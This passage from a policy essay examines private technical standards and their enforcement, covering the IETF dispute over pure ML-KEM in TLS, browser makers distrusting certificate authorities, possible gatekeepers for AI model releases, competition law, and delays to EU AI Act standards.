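Bernstein also suspected the US National Security Agency (NSA) of driving the draft. The agency sets rules for the cryptography that the US military buys and has a history of weakening standards, as with Dual EC, a random number generator with a backdoor. A supporter from Cisco had written that customers wanted ML-KEM alone and "that's what they're willing to buy". Bernstein took this as a reference to the NSA, but acknowledged that he knew of no official statement that the agency would refuse hybrids. He had evidence that some people wanted the draft in order to sell to certain customers, but not that the NSA knew of a weakness in ML-KEM.

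For months, nobody above the chairs formally ruled on whether they had judged the consensus correctly. The responsible area director, Paul Wouters, refused to process Bernstein's complaint because it came with a statement denying the IETF the usual rights to modify what participants submit. The IESG denied Bernstein's appeal on 1 October 2025 and told him to file again in a proper form. It explained in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (IESG, 2025) that RFC 2026 forbids leaders to ignore appeals or hide the outcomes, but does not require them to discuss appeals in public. After a second appeal, the IESG (2025) asked Wouters on 31 October to answer the question of consensus separately from the procedural dispute.

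Wouters sided with the chairs. He said that ML-KEM had no known basic flaw and had come out of a public competition lasting several years, and that the IETF still allowed elliptic curves on their own. He added that products already used ML-KEM alone and that publishing a document would let the group attach warnings. He concluded that the objections rested more on "personal opinions of risk and trust". He answered the arguments, as Resnick's method requires, but describing an objection as a personal opinion about risk does not show that it is wrong.

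The text still had to pass a working group last call, which it failed in December. Salowey (2025), in *WG Last Call*, reported for the chairs that the largest number of participants wanted to publish it as it stood. Many others wanted changes first, above all a statement about when a hybrid is the better choice, and a small but vocal number wanted no document at all. The chairs found no consensus and sent it back. The draft would have had a much better chance if they had only been counting supporters.

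Bernstein refiled his complaint about the adoption on 23 December and again on 16 January, in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026). In February the IAB (2026) published requirements for appeals, which must name the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. A second last call also failed to settle the matter, and a third ran from 24 June to 8 July. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee (2026) called on outsiders to join and oppose the draft. He said opponents had led 22 to 21 in the second round, a count the chairs never published. He also pointed out that an NSA employee had written in support. Viktor Dukhovni (2026) replied that publication would only provide a stable description for people who chose to use ML-KEM alone.

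On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who were already participants or had shown expertise. An official at the European Commission asked how they had arrived at this. Salowey answered that the messages were public, that no fixed threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis. The cryptographer Tanja Lange had written that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible result but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction and then refusing to explain it.

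By Resnick's account, the criticism should go further. Screening out newcomers does defend against a recruiting campaign like Lee's, and an IETF participant quoted in the same thread argued that the chairs could simply ignore them. But Resnick's defence was to ask newcomers whether they had anything new to say, and he wanted chairs to address a sound objection even if the person who raised it then disappeared. A list of the main objections, with the answer to each and why that answer was sufficient, would have been more useful to Lange than any percentage.

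The steering group opened a final last call on 30 July (IESG, *Last Call*, 2026) and later approved the draft. By October it was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication. The critics had won changes to the text. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) states that a hybrid stays secure if one part fails. The official registry will mark ML-KEM alone "N", meaning the IETF has made no statement about its suitability, while the main hybrid is recommended. Sellers will still get the published specification they had asked for, which they can cite to customers.

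According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the US government announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but did not say which. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) judges that these probably concern common elliptic curves, and notes that a recent Anthropic result on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, is not a practical break. If elliptic curves do turn out to be weak, a hybrid will protect users less against a flaw in ML-KEM than its supporters hoped. But its elliptic-curve half would still take an attacker some effort to break, and the speed of the discoveries is a reason not to rely on one method.

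### Objections to the design and objections to the aim

Testing can settle objections about whether a design will work, but not objections about whether it should be built at all. If an engineer predicts that a protocol will cause congestion, the group can test it, and has to change the protocol if the test goes badly. But someone who thinks browsers should not enforce studios' restrictions will not be persuaded by a decryption module that works perfectly. The group can outvote this person or give up the project.

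Many disputes combine technical questions with disagreements about aims. In EME, the engineers could limit how websites used the decryption module to track people, and they required that viewers be able to clear its identifiers. They could do much less about the objection to copy protection itself. The covenant was an attempt to turn that objection into a condition members could accept, but it would have required studios and software companies to give up a legal right, and they had no technical reason to do so. In the TLS dispute, researchers may one day discover whether ML-KEM is sound. Until then, participants have to decide how much protection against an unknown flaw is worth having, and whether the IETF should describe a riskier option because customers want it. Advertisers and privacy advocates had a similar disagreement over Do Not Track.

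This problem would be harder to handle for a release norm. Suppose a committee is writing a rule on when developers may publish the weights of a model that is very good at biology. One member, a biosecurity specialist, worries that someone will use the model to make a weapon. Another, who runs a university laboratory in a small country, worries that a few foreign companies will control who can do modern research.

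Evidence bears on much of the two members' disagreement. Researchers can test whether the model helps a novice more than existing tools do, and how quickly someone can remove its safeguards. They can check whether equally capable weights are already available, in which case withholding this model's weights achieves little, and how many laboratories like the second member's get access when a company offers it to vetted users. A good committee could settle some of these questions, and either member might change their mind.

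But suppose the evidence leads them to agree on everything that can be measured. Both accept that publication adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths, and that withholding the weights would leave three companies in control of the field for several years. The laboratory head thinks preventing that control is worth 100 expected deaths, and the specialist disagrees. They may also object to the calculation, since the deaths and the benefits of access would fall on different people. A chair could truthfully report that the group had considered the specialist's objection, but not that anyone had answered it.

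The specialist also argues that the committee should wait because publication is irreversible. That is a strong reason for delay when better evidence is coming. The laboratory head can reply that concentrated power is also hard to undo, because companies that control a technology can use the delay to make themselves indispensable. How fast this happens is partly a question of fact, so research might resolve some of this disagreement too.

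Resnick's objection to trading has less force in such a case. When engineers trade concessions, the faults stay in the protocol and harm its users. But a bargain is a normal way to settle a disagreement between people who want different things. The two members might agree to withhold the weights for a year while the government prepares defences, and then publish them. Rough consensus gives a chair no method for finding such a bargain, or for deciding who may make one on everyone else's behalf.

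### What to do when disagreement lasts

The least demanding way to handle dissent is to let the losing side publish its reasons. At the W3C, Council members who disagree with a decision can write a minority opinion. This gives a legislature, or a committee that later revises the standard, an argument that the majority would otherwise have left out. But publishing a dissent protects nobody in the meantime, which matters a great deal if the minority was right about the danger of a model that anyone can now download.

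A standard can also include options, as the IETF did for TLS with a recommended hybrid and a separate document for ML-KEM alone. Lange worried that readers would take any published IETF document as an endorsement, and a buyer who never checks the registry may well do so. Options also work best when the people who choose bear the consequences. A release norm could offer two acceptable ways to run a safety test, or stricter and looser rules for vetting users. It could not usefully offer publishing weights as an option, since a single developer who took it would make the decision for everyone.

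Dissenters can leave and write a rival standard. Browser makers did this successfully with HTML because they could put their version into their browsers. EFF had no browser, so when it resigned, the W3C lost a persistent critic and EME went ahead unchanged. If there were two rival release norms, a developer that wanted to publish weights would join the one that allowed it.

Legislatures are better placed to decide between aims. They decide openly by majority vote, voters can remove their members, and they can compensate those who lose. In the EME dispute, the threat to researchers came from a statute, so the covenant could have protected them only against companies that signed it. The US Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions to that statute, widened one for security research in 2018. But legislatures are slow, and their laws mostly apply only within their own borders,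 which model weights can cross. Lawmakers would also need the committee's help with the facts, such as how quickly people can remove a model's safeguards.

Finally, a committee can publish nothing, as the IETF did with wiretapping. This favors people who prefer the existing arrangement, even though it looks neutral. Without a norm or a law, developers may publish their weights if they want to, which would please the laboratory head. But companies that don't publish could still decide who gets access, which the laboratory head fears. Both members might therefore accept a narrow norm that requires agreed tests and a notice period before developers publish weights, and states that the committee could not agree on whether they should publish them at all.

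## Enforcement without the state

A committee that agreed on such a narrow norm, with tests and a notice period before anyone publishes weights, would still have to get reluctant developers to follow it. It cannot fine anyone, and it may lose its legal protection if it tries to force firms to adopt its texts. But developers may depend on another company that cares whether they comply. A chokepoint is a party that can enforce a private rule by refusing to deal with those who break it. In the earlier example, a firm would wait only if it stood to lose more than 2 by shipping its model early. A firm cut off from its customers would lose most of the 10 it hoped to earn.

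### How browsers police certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank, because an impostor can encrypt a connection too. A certificate authority supplies this evidence by checking that an applicant controls a web address, then signing a certificate, a file that ties the address to the applicant's key. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. If a site's certificate comes from an authority that isn't on the list, the visitor sees a full-page warning instead of the site. Any authority on the list can normally vouch for any address, so one careless authority endangers every website.

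The authorities and the browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which its *Bylaws* describe as a voluntary gathering with no corporate status. According to the Forum's *Vote Results on Ballot FORUM-022*, a proposal needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and 50% plus one of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. More than half of the active members must also take part. In April 2025 the Forum agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages to 47 days, which limits how long anyone can use a stolen one. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities and all four browser makers in favour, none against, and five authorities abstaining.

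Browser makers have more power than certificate authorities, even though the voting rules make the two sides look like equals. An authority has little to sell if browsers won't accept its certificates. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates with longer lives anyway, and Google and Mozilla followed.

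Nor does the Forum punish anyone. Each browser maker decides for itself whom to trust. Three removals show how they have used that power.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Attackers broke into its network in June 2011 and on 10 July made a false certificate for Google's addresses. Staff found 128 false certificates in a routine check on 19 July and more over the following days, and cancelled them without warning Mozilla. In August someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections in Iran, until Google's Chrome browser warned a user there, who posted about it in a Google forum. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, reported for the security firm Fox-IT that the attackers had issued 531 fraudulent certificates. About 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them Iranian, had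 checked the status of the Google certificate. DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated software, and one weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates.

The breach became public on 29 August, and Mozilla removed DigiNotar that week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, that nobody could tell how many false certificates existed, and that people were already using them. Microsoft and Google also withdrew trust, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for government sites, at the Dutch government's request. It ended the exemption days later, after the government audited DigiNotar and changed its assessment. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

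Symantec was a much larger authority, which sold certificates under names such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to a series of questionable certificates. The investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable after months of public debate:

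- From December 2017, Chrome would not trust new certificates from Symantec's old systems.
- In April 2018 it would drop certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016.
- In October 2018 it would drop the rest.

Google first proposed starting the removal in August 2017, and Mozilla proposed late that year, but Google settled on the later dates after hearing from Symantec and others. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, another certificate authority, instead of rebuilding it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, described the removal as a consensus among browser makers.

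Entrust's certificates broke the Forum's rules, sometimes in small ways such as wrong data in the state or province field, and the company repeatedly failed to do what it had promised afterwards. These failures involved no known attack. Wilson, who manages Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, asked for a full report by 7 June 2024. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, eventually setting the date at 12 November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, a notice to users of its list, warned that further breaches could bring the removal forward. On 31 July Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, gave Entrust until the end of November. He wrote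 that its new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and broken. Certificates issued before the deadlines kept working. Entrust arranged to vet customers for another authority. In January 2025 France (2025), in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, answered questions about his company's purchase of the rest of Entrust's certificate business.

A reader of Mozilla's 2011 announcement objected that the company had acted as "Judge, Jury and Executioner", and that innocent customers of DigiNotar suffered for it. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on Mozilla's list, that anyone who disagreed could use another browser, and that leaving DigiNotar on the list would have put many more people at risk. His argument about risk is strong, since attackers were using the certificates, but the one about choice is weaker, because Microsoft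 and Google had made the same decision and a website owner can't choose which browser visitors use. Entrust got a better process than DigiNotar, with public incident reports, a chance to answer and published reasons, but it still had no outside body to appeal to.

A certificate authority's size also seems to affect how it is treated. DigiNotar lost browsers' trust within days, while Symantec had more than a year. The active attack on DigiNotar explains much of that difference, but so does the number of websites that would have stopped working if browsers had dropped Symantec as quickly. When Comodo, a large authority, also issued false certificates in 2011, Mozilla blocked those certificates but kept Comodo on its list, explaining that Comodo had reported the problem at once. One reader listed Comodo among the "too-big-to-fail" authorities, and others asked why Mozilla still trusted it. A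 frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users could expect at least as much patience.

### Email, domain names and card payments

By 2015 engineers had published three ways for a mail server to check that a message came from the address it claimed, but many senders had not set them up. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 bulk senders would have to use them to get their mail delivered. Google applied the full requirements to anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and later said that its users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Microsoft set similar rules for Outlook in 2025. The specifications had hardly changed, but the big mailbox providers had made compliance a condition of reaching their users.

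ICANN does this by contract. It decides who runs top-level domains such as ".com" and which companies, called registrars, may sell names in them. Since 1999 registrars have had to impose a dispute procedure on every customer. To win, a trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. Panels can cancel or transfer a name but can't award money, and a holder who loses has ten business days to go to court before the registrar acts. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, handles more than 6,000 such cases a year. Liu thought engineers could not settle who should have a valuable name, and the procedure gave an answer, though only for cases of bad faith. The United States government also had a part in it, asking the UN agency to propose a solution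 and supervising ICANN until 2016.

Card companies also rely on contracts. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council in 2006 to maintain a security standard for anyone who handles card data. The banks that process a shop's payments pass the requirement on to the shop, and can fine it or cut it off. Compliance is still patchy. Verizon, which assesses businesses against the standard, found that only 27.9% of organisations fully maintained it in 2019. Auditors certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December.

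### What a chokepoint needs

These cases suggest four conditions.

- There are few gatekeepers, and rule-breakers have no way around them. Four companies make the browsers that matter, and a website's certificate is useless unless browsers accept it.
- Breaches are visible. Chrome has required authorities to record new certificates in public logs since 2018, and anyone can search them. Andrew Ayer, who runs a company that monitors certificates, found Symantec's questionable ones that way. Nobody can look inside a shop's network like this, which helps explain why the card standard works less well.
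- Gatekeepers can adjust the penalty and reverse it. Browser makers could let Entrust's old certificates run out, and Wilson hoped the company would eventually regain trust. Cruder tools do more damage. Other software reuses Mozilla's list, and Ayer, in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, warned that the removal would disrupt it as well.
- Gatekeepers gain by acting. A browser that sends people to impostors loses users, mailbox providers don't want spam, and card companies and banks bear the cost of fraud. The incentive can also be mixed. Google has run its own certificate authority since 2017, so it now judges competitors.

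### Who could refuse to deal with an AI developer

No candidate for this role in AI meets all four conditions.

| Candidate | Few, and hard to avoid? | Can see breaches? | Penalty reversible? | Gains by refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Few, but large developers can build their own data centres | Partly | Yes | Seldom |
| Model-hosting sites | Few, but easy to avoid | Yes, for what people upload | Yes, though copies remain | Little |
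| App stores | Two, but a website avoids them | Only the app | Yes | Sometimes |
| Corporate and public buyers | Many, except for large governments | With outside evidence | Yes | Yes, for faults that harm them |
| Insurers | Fairly few, but developers can go without | With outside evidence | Yes | Yes, for losses they cover |
| Certified auditors | Few with the skills | Yes, if the developer gives access | Yes | No, the developer pays them |

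Cloud providers seem to have the most power to enforce release norms, but they have conflicts of interest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing and could refuse to run a model that had skipped its tests. However, Google builds frontier models itself, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, so they would be judging their own partners and rivals. They also make money by hosting models. Microsoft and Amazon were both offering DeepSeek's R1 to their customers within ten days of the Chinese company publishing it in January 2025.

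Hosting sites can act quickly. In 2022 Hugging Face, the largest, disabled downloads of a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. But developers don't need any particular site to release a model. In 2023 the French company Mistral released one through a file-sharing link, and Meta's LLaMA weights, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, spread the same way. DeepSeek's phone app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in January 2025 when the privacy regulator questioned the company, but anyone could still download its model weights.

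The timing of the penalty also matters more for model weights than for certificates. When browser makers dropped DigiNotar, the false certificates stopped working in updated browsers, but a hosting site that removes a dangerous model can't stop people who already have it from using it. Gatekeepers would therefore have to demand evidence before the release, as browser makers do when they require certificate authorities to pass regular audits.

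Buyers and insurers have a commercial reason to ask for that evidence. A hospital doesn't want a system that leaks records, and an insurer doesn't want to pay for the leak. Their interest covers harm to themselves or their customers, but not to a stranger whose computer someone attacks with the same model, unless a court makes the developer or the buyer pay. Governments are an exception, because they buy on a large scale and answer for the public's safety. Auditors can supply the evidence but can't make anybody care about it. DigiNotar, like Target, had regular outside audits before its breach.

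### The Appia Foundation

The new Appia Foundation aims to make such evidence easier to produce and compare. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts shared software projects for industry, launched it on 17 June 2026 to write open specifications for assessing AI systems. These will turn general standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, into criteria that an assessor can test. One layer of the specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors check them.

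The specifications will come in modules, and evidence will pass down the supply chain. Suppose a bank buys a loan-screening tool from a software firm that built it on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would show that its model meets the relevant modules, the software firm would add evidence about its tool, and the bank would assess only its own use of the tool. Developers would have a commercial reason to comply, because if they had no evidence to pass on, the firms below them would have to assess the model themselves or choose another.

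The 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with buyers such as Mastercard and Siemens and a testing company, Nemko. Armilla AI, which works on AI insurance, joined because shared criteria would let underwriters price the risk. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes third parties checking whether a system meets a standard. OpenAI also wants assessors of frontier models to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how they checked the results.

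Appia could therefore help make breaches visible, the condition most gatekeepers meet least well, but it adds no gatekeeper. Nemko Digital points out that meeting the specifications is a technical result with no legal status of its own, so it will matter only as far as buyers, insurers or regulators insist on it. All 13 founders are companies, and several would be subject to the criteria or sell assessments against them. The launch plan also covers whether a system is fit for customers to use, not whether a developer should publish a model's weights or wait.

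### How companies have kept their promises

Without a gatekeeper, AI companies have mostly made public pledges, and researchers have begun to check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It broke each commitment into specific points and based the scores on the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

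A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have strong security that it doesn't describe. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its promises. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. Certificate authorities could not use secrecy as a defense once their certificates were in public logs.

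Two broader measures from late 2025 point the same way, though neither tested particular pledges. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates what developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may come from changes to some of the questions and the addition of new companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, had experts grade eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade, a C+, and the three Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, received grades around D. Customers could keep buying from any of them, so a poor score had little effect on them beyond some embarrassment.

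### Rivals who agree to hold back

Competition law limits what the gatekeepers and developers could do together. Under the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, rivals generally may not agree to restrict output, and an agreement to postpone products closely resembles one. Good intentions don't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Those firms had agreed to do less for the public, while AI developers would be agreeing to do more, but the case shows that competition law can apply to agreements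 about technical development as well as prices.

Shutting others out carries a similar legal risk. American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and ran a private system to detect and punish offenders. They said they were protecting themselves from piracy, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941. In 1988 it allowed a case to proceed against steel-conduit makers who had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. A group of developers that persuaded cloud companies to refuse open-weight rivals would invite comparison with both cases.

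The certificate system shows one way to reduce the danger. The Forum's members write the rules together, but each browser maker decides separately whom to remove. The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move* noted that Google acted on its own, although others were unhappy with Entrust too. Acting separately caused some confusion because Google and Mozilla chose different dates, and one participant asked Wilson why they couldn't match. AI companies could similarly agree on tests, and each cloud provider or buyer could decide how to respond to a developer that failed them. US law is also more lenient toward standards bodies than toward ordinary agreements among competitors, weighing their benefits and limiting damages.

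This separation doesn't work for a joint delay, which depends on developers agreeing to wait. A developer deciding alone still has the reason to ship described in the earlier example. The firms would need the state's permission to make such an agreement, so enforcement would involve the state. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

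### Developers who never signed

An agreement among the largest American companies would also leave out developers that can publish strong models without them. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets almost anyone copy, modify and sell it. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models under similar terms and runs its own hosting site, ModelScope. If Hugging Face refused to host Qwen models, Alibaba could still distribute them, though it would lose some convenience and some foreign users. As the earlier example showed, a newcomer like DeepSeek or Alibaba also raises the penalty needed to make the others comply.

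Western gatekeepers still have some influence. If cloud providers, insurers and corporate buyers all refused models without test evidence, a Chinese developer that wanted foreign business would have reason to provide it. But this pressure works best on legitimate customers, such as a hospital considering an untested model. It would do little to stop the people the biosecurity specialist was worried about, because a criminal group can download the weights and run them on its own machines without insurance or a buyer's contract.

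A norm can still be useful. While outside developers trail the frontier, a delay by the leaders gives defenders time to repair software before comparable models are free to download. The outside developers could also adopt the norm. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and later that year 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic ones. A standards process that included Chinese participants from the start would be more likely to reach these developers than one run by their American competitors. But their pledges also carry no penalty, and the gatekeepers that could impose one within China are Chinese companies answerable to their own government.

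### Private standards as a second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards while accepting that they are imperfect. They ask whether private standards would do better than the realistic alternatives. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it a "nirvana" fallacy to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an unachievable ideal. They mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. Regulators, they argue, know less about AI than the companies do and struggle to hire experts, and a mistaken mandatory specification binds everyone until the regulator changes it. Private bodies can try several approaches at once, revise them sooner and work across borders.

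Mueller and Yoo's examples include the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption design of the 1990s that gave police a way to decrypt communications. Few people adopted it after a researcher found serious flaws. Wi-Fi, by contrast, won the market for home networks from Bluetooth because it was faster and had a longer range. These cases support the claim that governments choose technical designs badly. They are weaker evidence that standards can restrain firms, since people who bought Wi-Fi wanted what it did. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some AI standards, such as those against biased decisions, would cost firms money without an immediate benefit, but they offer several reasons why firms would follow them anyway.

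The main source of pressure on firms is the threat of regulation. Firms that expect a stricter law if they behave badly have reason to adopt a decent standard first, and Mueller and Yoo cite economic research that found this effect. But the threat has to be credible. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes governments moving away from regulation during 2025. The United States replaced an order focused on harms with one focused on removing barriers, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, and Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails. Yoo welcomes the change because he thinks standards should help companies build useful products as well as reduce harm, but it weakens the earlier argument. If firms comply because they fear a law, a standard loses force whenever politicians lose interest in regulating, and developers can wait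 for that to happen.

Existing law is a steadier source of pressure. Mueller and Yoo point out that someone injured by a careless developer can already sue, and that following a recognised standard can help a company show it took reasonable care. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that falsely claims to follow a standard. These laws give American firms a reason to comply, though the rule against false claims also gives them a reason to promise less. These laws do much less against a foreign developer whom a victim can't easily take to court, or against weights that a stranger has modified.

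They also expect public opinion to stop a race to the bottom. If companies moved to a more lenient standards body while civil society groups stayed behind and wrote a stricter text, customers might punish those companies, and legislators might step in. This could happen, but when EFF resigned from the W3C over copy protection, customers showed little sign of punishing browser makers, which kept the feature. A company that sells mainly to other businesses, or gives its model away, has less to fear from the public.

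Their position on competition law is consistent, but it excludes the strictest release norms. They want government to police anticompetitive conduct in standards bodies and leave adoption voluntary, so their system would produce tests, disclosure formats and security practices more readily than binding release delays. They respond to concerns about capture by arguing that large firms also dominate lobbying and public consultations, and that AI companies have differing interests. Large firms do influence regulators, but frontier developers mostly share the same interests on testing thresholds.

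The comparison with traditional regulation also covers fewer options than governments have. Mueller and Yoo say they mostly left out other combinations for lack of space. Browser makers could enforce the certificate rules because nobody could sell a certificate without them. Model weights need no gatekeeper once they are published, so a more promising combination might be a law that requires developers to test before publication and a private body that writes the tests.

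## When law adopts a private standard

Since 1985, European Union lawmakers have stated what a product must achieve and left private standards bodies to work out the technical detail. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses this method for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. For general-purpose models, including the frontier models behind ChatGPT and Claude, lawmakers chose a code of practice instead. The code is much closer to a norm for releasing models, but the standards have a longer record in the courts and show what happens when a legislature lets its timetable depend on a private committee.

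### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described the five-step procedure in its reply to the Ombudsman.

1. The Commission requests a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas. According to Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, these include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
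2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they have no vote and don't write the text. Anyone can comment on the finished draft in a public enquiry, and national standards bodies then vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses the result. It often hires consultants for this, but for AI it relies on its own staff, who work from a checklist. Tests must be reproducible, for example, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. In a trial run in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail.
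4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.
5. A company that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

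Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the software to be accurate enough for its purpose. Without a standard, the firm has to choose its own tests and persuade the authorities that they are adequate. If there is a cited standard, the firm can run the tests it specifies and is presumed to comply, so an authority that still has doubts must find the fault. The standard is voluntary, but a firm that uses other methods loses this presumption. Most firms will therefore prefer the standard, which gives the people who write it a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice.

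The Commission told the Ombudsman that it can check whether a standard fits the law but can't interfere with the technical content. Hennessy and Mügge, who studied more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record, found this separation less clear. They concluded that officials had joined the committee's discussions to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. They describe a dilemma in which the EU needs outside experts to write rules that are too political to leave entirely to them, but heavy official pressure could damage the standing of European standards in general.

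### Late standards and a later law

The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a Council of the EU timeline. In 2025 it issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, when companies were due to start complying with the high-risk rules. By autumn 2025 it was clear that the committee would miss that deadline too. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the end of 2026 as the target.

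CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system* (2026). Companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity until the Commission reviews the text and cites it. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several other standards would not arrive until April 2027, nearly four years after the first request.

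Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames a tight timetable, limited resources and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. The committee also had to reach consensus among an unusually large and varied membership. Hennessy and Mügge cite a 2025 figure of more than 1,000 experts. Industry's share is disputed, since the committee's own survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

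The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The preamble gives the late standards as a main reason, along with member states' slowness in setting up their own authorities. The Commission is also drafting guidance in case the standards miss the new dates. The Act would also let it write its own rules, called common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

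This arrangement rewards delay, because a company that expects a standard to cost it money gains time whenever the committee fails to agree. No public evidence shows that anyone on JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and the committee had plenty of honest reasons to be late. But a law on releasing models would need a better default. For instance, lawmakers could have the regulator write a strict rule that applies from a fixed date until the committee produces something better. Developers would then have a reason to help the committee finish.

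### A code for general-purpose models

The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons. Until a harmonised standard exists, they can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

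The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which ran from September 2024 to July 2025. More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. They chaired four working groups and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants commented on three drafts, and the experts decided what to change.

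This design avoided some familiar problems. Because nobody voted, no company could swing the outcome by sending more people, as Microsoft's partners did in Sweden. The experts also finished in about ten months, some two months after the legal deadline. But the participants could only advise, and no chair had to show that the group had reached even rough consensus or that someone had answered each serious objection.

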